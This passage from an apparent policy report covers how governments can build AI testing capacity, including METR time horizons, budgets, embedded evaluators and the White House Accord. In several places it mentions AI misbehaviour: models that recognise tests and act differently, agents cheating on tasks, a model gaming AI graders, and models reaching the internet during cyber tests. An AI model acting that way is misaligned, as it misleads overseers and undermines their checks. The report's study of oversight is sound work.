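Developers spend far more than either government, but Anthropic's $12 billion in operating expenses covers only 2025, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a narrower measure, the value of the coding agents its researchers use. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62 percent from September. At that rate it would double in about six weeks, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

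At $2,400 a day, the cost comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, about three times the top salary for technical staff at the British institute. Giving 100 testers the same use of AI models at list prices would cost $60 million a year, or about two-thirds of the institute's budget for 2025/26. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but a government would need a discount or free credits to pay less.

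### How far to trust the doubling times

A single time-horizon estimate can be very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where it would fail. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The November update added longer tasks, but its title still describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

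The human times are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) thought correcting for such errors might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent.

These errors matter less for the doubling time. If every time horizon is too high by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, although the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size equals about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR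 had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter and recent progress look slower than it was.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from real work because they are self-contained and software can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that the tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than the trend suggests, and that the gap is widening.

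OpenAI's own figures support the first part of Naam's argument. In October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their time horizon on that work was therefore only about three hours, while METR's tests at the time suggested a week.

Growth is harder to judge from the same figures. In March the agents succeeded at 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded at 35 percent of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could do at that low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam found much slower growth between June and October at an 80 percent success rate, a standard that would matter more to an employer who needs reliable work. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also noted OpenAI's warning that its staff may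 have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved.

Government testers need to know how quickly AI is improving in the areas they test, and in hacking it has improved fast. In November 2025, AISI estimated from its own tests that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI did not publish the 4.7-month estimate until May, when it may already have been out of date.

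AI may improve more slowly in areas other than hacking. Software can check whether a hacking attempt worked, which makes it easier to train models to hack. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but cautioned that it might not extend to work whose results are hard to verify. METR (2026) found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. A team that studies manipulation or laboratory work may therefore have more time than one that studies hacking, though it also has less evidence of how quickly models are improving.

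### Do testers have to grow as fast as the models?

Testing a model that can do tasks eight times as long does not take eight times as many people. METR has about 30 people, and its chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* A small team can test many models because it can reuse the same tasks. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people then review any runs that look like cheating. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. At a four-month doubling time, the best models' time horizon grows by only about 8 percent in two weeks. Even so, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models it had no results for, and it said its capacity was limited.

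Having suitable tests is harder than running them. A test is useful only while models still fail some of its tasks. If it has to last *T* months, its longest tasks need to be 2^(T/d) times as long as the ones today's models can do half the time. Suppose that is one working week:

| The test has to last | Longest task, 7-month doubling | Longest task, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
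| 2 years | About 11 weeks | 64 weeks |

Timing three experts on an eight-week task would take 24 weeks of paid work, and a 64-week task would take longer than the test's designers could wait. Testers will probably have to estimate more of these times or stop comparing models with people this way.

AISI is already running short of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. The longest task in the set it uses to estimate cyber time horizons would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped how much text it could process. Without that cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Harder tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months on its "Zero Energy" cyber range, and if time horizons double every four months, they grow to about 2.4 times their original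 length in that time.

Testing safeguards can also take more staff time as the safeguards improve. The effort needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between models released six months apart. A team growing as fast as AISI's did in 2024 and 2025 would grow by only about 55 percent in six months. But AISI said that safeguards had not improved this much everywhere.

Advisers have a similar problem with written reports. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started issuing updates to their International AI Safety Report because one edition a year was too slow. The UK government has said it wants to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". By this standard, an experienced unit with good tests can keep up with individual releases, but it will fall behind if it takes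 much longer than a doubling time to replace a test that has become too easy for models.

### Can AI do part of the testers' work?

If AI could do more of the testing, testers' capacity would grow as models improve. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and human reviewers make the final decision. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models, a task similar to watching a long test.

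AI is much worse at creating tests. OpenAI's agents succeeded 29 percent of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

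This help with running tests saves governments less time than help with designing them would, because running a test takes weeks and designing one can take months. A success rate of 29 percent could still be useful if an expert can quickly pick out the good attempts. The rate may also rise, since the agents' success at four-to-eight-hour research tasks went from 13 to 35 percent between March and October.

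AI graders may also share the faults of the models they test. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a critical review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one reviewer's impression, but if it is right, an automated grader could approve bad work from the models that governments most need to examine.

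To avoid having a model grade its own work, testers can use a model from a different developer or an open-weight model they run themselves. But companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may miss the same mistakes. Testers can also have people check a random sample of runs. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of runs, because checking 200 randomly chosen runs gives almost as precise an error rate for 100,000 runs as for 1,000. But the reviewers have to be able to recognize mistakes, which will be harder when each run represents weeks of expert work.

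Automation could also make governments more dependent on the companies. If a developer withdrew its models, testers would lose both their tools and the systems they wanted to test. METR already gets free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies.

Sharing tests is a safer way to save labor. AISI made more of its research software free to use in June 2026, a month after it announced an agreement to share methods and findings with Australia's institute.

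### How many years the forecasts leave

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts when AI will be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company, a milestone it calls the "automated coder". Its forecasters' median dates range from about 2028 to 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050.

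These are forecasts of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires an AI that is better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could arrive many years earlier. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the median would be somewhat later.

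The table shows how much time a government would have before each event if it decided in January 2027 to create a testing unit. It places each event in the middle of its year.

| Forecast | Time from the decision | Left after Britain's 13 months to first regular results | Left after the EU's 30 months to legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, 2028 | 1.5 years | 5 months | None (a year late) |
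| Automated coder, 2030 | 3.5 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| AGI, 2050 | 23.5 years | 22.4 years | 21 years |

If the 2050 forecast is right, a government could build a unit, replace it and train a generation of testers before AGI arrives. But if AGI arrives in 2028, a new unit set up as quickly as the British one would have time for only one or two rounds of tests, and an office on the EU's schedule would not yet have its powers.

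Someone whose median forecast is 2028 thinks the event is as likely to come before that date as after it. METR's study of Anthropic is a reason to take the earlier dates more seriously, while the low success rates on ordinary research work at OpenAI are a reason to doubt them. Even someone who accepts the 2050 date has to plan for harmful abilities that arrive long before AGI, because models could already break into the British institute's hardest simulated network in 2026.

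## What to build first when timelines may be short

A government that expects transformative AI within a few years has to decide whether to fund a small team of testers or a permanent institution first. The team can start within months, but the next government may disband or ignore it. A permanent institution with its own law, career structure and secure laboratories can outlast several governments, but it may be ready too late.

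### The case for speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks politics moves too slowly for AI. His essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" compares the political system to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one to two years.

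In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set common standards voluntarily while legislators worked. He argued that companies could "greatly reduce the risk" of a serious failure if they spent an extra year or two making models safer (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

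Amodei also wants something durable. Anthropic has proposed a US law under which the largest developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months, and a government agency could block dangerous models. The power to block could be a much heavier burden on Anthropic than the hiring rule, which would change little for the company because it already works with several evaluators.

### The case for patience

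In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They favor resilience, meaning a society's general ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they want more technical expertise in government whichever forecast is right. On this view, it makes sense to spread experts among the regulators of hospitals, banks and other users of AI, rather than concentrate them in one laboratory.

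Kapoor has also pointed out that no standard way exists to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. He told the Associated Press that when an agent books a flight, older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way. A unit that opens in a hurry may therefore soon have to replace its first tests.

Both sides want governments to hire more experts, but they disagree about where the danger is. If a model can do great harm while it is still on its developer's computers, governments need testers with access to it soon. If most harm comes from how organizations use AI, governments have more time, and the experts should be closer to those organizations.

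A unit set up quickly can also help a government build a lasting one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation tends to come in short bursts after long lulls, often because something has frightened people. Legislators who already have a draft law and a working team of testers can make better use of such a burst than those who start from nothing.

### Five ways to start

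| Option | Time to first use | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand an existing unit | Months, or longer if the legislature must first provide money | Growth stops when the budget does | The UK institute roughly tripled its technical staff in 15 months |
| Borrow staff from universities, non-profits or companies | Weeks to months | They leave, and some may return to a company they tested | A non-profit lent the British task force both of its founders |
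| Pay independent evaluators | About five months from the deadline for bids to the choice of a winner | They still need the developer's permission to test unreleased models | The EU's contract for weapons-related tests |
| License private auditors | Probably years, if a law has to come first | The company being audited may choose and pay its auditor | The draft Great American AI Act, which has not passed |
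| Rely on an ally's institute | At once, if the ally has results to share | The ally can stop sharing | The US center's first published tests, done jointly with the British |

A government that already has a competent unit should usually expand it first, since the unit has leaders, tools and agreements with developers. A government without one could borrow staff and use an ally's results while it hires its own people. Intelligence agencies can also start quickly, but they tend to keep their findings secret.

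Private auditing can begin before a licensing law exists. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter. Desai's own firm sells AI audits, and she admits that better methods do not guarantee a credible result. Without a license or an agreed standard, customers have to judge the auditor themselves.

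### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

Outside evaluators previously tested mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

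- A model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release.
- Safety depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as how it monitors models.
- A model may recognize a test and behave differently.

Apollo, a research organization that tests whether models deceive their developers, argued that testing finished models could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument applies equally to governments, whose pre-deployment tests also come late in development.

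Anthropic moved faster than OpenAI. On 15 October, 33 days after its promise, it announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, is harder to defend. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria call for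 independence and rule out evaluators who own shares in Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time on site |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately its monitoring | Not stated |
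| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings, to find and fix problems during training | Not stated |

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomed the program as a whole but did not think it met Altman's promise.

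Other researchers agreed that the access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI.

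OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is reasonable for a pilot program, but OpenAI itself promised "employee-like access."

### Who decides what to publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

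Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. When the problem is a security flaw, this delay protects the public as well as the company. The delay is harder to justify when evaluators find that the company broke one of its own rules.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI include a useful compromise. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency".

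The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence on a developer can affect even a critical report. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that when deciding how to write the report, they considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident.

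### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

- controls on its models, including monitoring during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
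- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves the companies to develop standards together and does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

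Desai pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a company could probably count either a critical public report or a private consulting project as outside evaluation. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

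Even so, the accord was faster than legislation. OpenAI announced its assessors 48 days after signing the accord, while the American bill to license auditors was still a draft five months after its release. A government could use the first audits to learn what a law should require, if it has people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Why governments still need their own experts

An official without technical training may take "the evaluators found no evidence of deception" to mean the model is safe. An expert would ask which versions of the model they examined, how long they had, what the company withheld, and whether their method would have detected deception. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the agents' output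 was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators disclosed this problem, but someone in government has to be able to judge how much it affects the findings.

Government experts can also compare results across companies that offer different terms, which private evaluators usually cannot. Courts need this expertise too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state will need people who can explain the evidence, and an evaluator who depends on OpenAI for access might be reluctant to testify against it.

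Private evaluators can be better funded than government ones. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, far more than the US center received in its first three budget years. Philanthropists are therefore paying for testing that taxpayers might otherwise have to fund, but they can change their priorities and don't answer to voters. METR also reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A government that relies on private evaluators still has to check how well they protect what they know.

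A country that cannot afford a testing laboratory could still hire a few people who understand evaluations well enough to commission them and challenge the results. They would be useful whether the country later built its own institute or kept buying tests.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a government has $60 million to spend over the next three years. It can test models now, or it can build a long-term institution by training scientists, setting up laboratories and preparing a law. The numbers are illustrative.

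- **Testing now:** The first $20 million finds 20 serious faults within three years. The next $20 million finds 10 more and the last $20 million finds 5, because testers start with the riskiest models.
- **Long-term institution:** It finds nothing for three years. After that, the first $20 million finds 3 faults a year, the next adds 2 a year and the last adds 1.

Transformative AI arrives in either 3 or 15 years, and only faults that testers find before then count.

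| Testing now | Long-term institution | Faults found, 3-year timeline | Faults found, 15-year timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $0 | 35 | 35 |
| $40 million | $20 million | 30 | 66 |
| $20 million | $40 million | 20 | 80 |
| $0 | $60 million | 0 | 72 |

Spending $40 million on testing and $20 million on the institution does well under both timelines, finding 86 percent of the best possible total over three years and about 83 percent over 15. The reverse split is best over 15 years but finds only 57 percent of the best total over three. Spending everything on the institution is a poor choice because it finds nothing in three years and isn't the best option even over 15.

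A government that wants to find the most faults on average should still choose the larger institution unless it thinks the 3-year timeline is more than about 58 percent likely. But finding a fault may matter more in the short timeline, because there is less time to discover it another way. If each fault found in the short timeline counts double, the threshold falls to about 41 percent.

The long-term institution may also not last. Congress, for example, stopped funding its own technology office in 1995. If there is a 50% chance that a later government closes the new institution after three years, the larger institution's expected total over 15 years falls from 80 to 50 and the smaller one's falls from 66 to 48, so the larger one's lead shrinks from 14 to 2.

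Some spending is worthwhile whether timelines are short or long. A tester can examine models this year and train new staff later, and a secure computer network remains useful after the first tests. A government can also require contractors to hand over the tests they build and to teach its staff to run them. A contract that produces only a report on one model has little value once that model is out of date.

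### Capture, immature methods and false assurance

A government building quickly may have to recruit from AI companies, use their models and accept their terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked with the British task force in its first months, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Building slowly does not remove this dependence, because a government with no testers has to rely on what the companies say their models can do. A government building quickly can adopt some protections immediately, such as paying its testers from public funds, publishing their conflicts of interest and using more than one evaluator. These measures do more to reduce financial dependence on the companies than to reduce dependence on them for access.

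The methods are also immature. If a government writes today's tests into a law or a ten-year contract, it may have to keep using them after they stop working. Some tests are dangerous to run. OpenAI included a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in a list of incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside organizations. The institute had enabled internet access and switched off some safeguards to make the test realistic.

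Testers improve their methods by using them, so waiting would not necessarily produce better ones. The British institute ran its early hacking exercises on advanced models and learned that the exercises were too easy. A government can commit to a team for many years while letting the team change its tests. The government should build secure test environments before it runs the most dangerous tests, even if this delays the first results.

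False assurance is harder to prevent. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces, so some problems will go unexamined. The public may still assume that a company with resident evaluators is safe.

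Krell would still prefer to have the six researchers, and a small team can find real problems in whatever it has time to examine. To avoid misleading people, evaluators need to report what they could not check as prominently as what they found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions. A government could therefore ask each company to publish which findings it acted on, which it rejected and why. Government experts would then have to judge whether the reasons were good.
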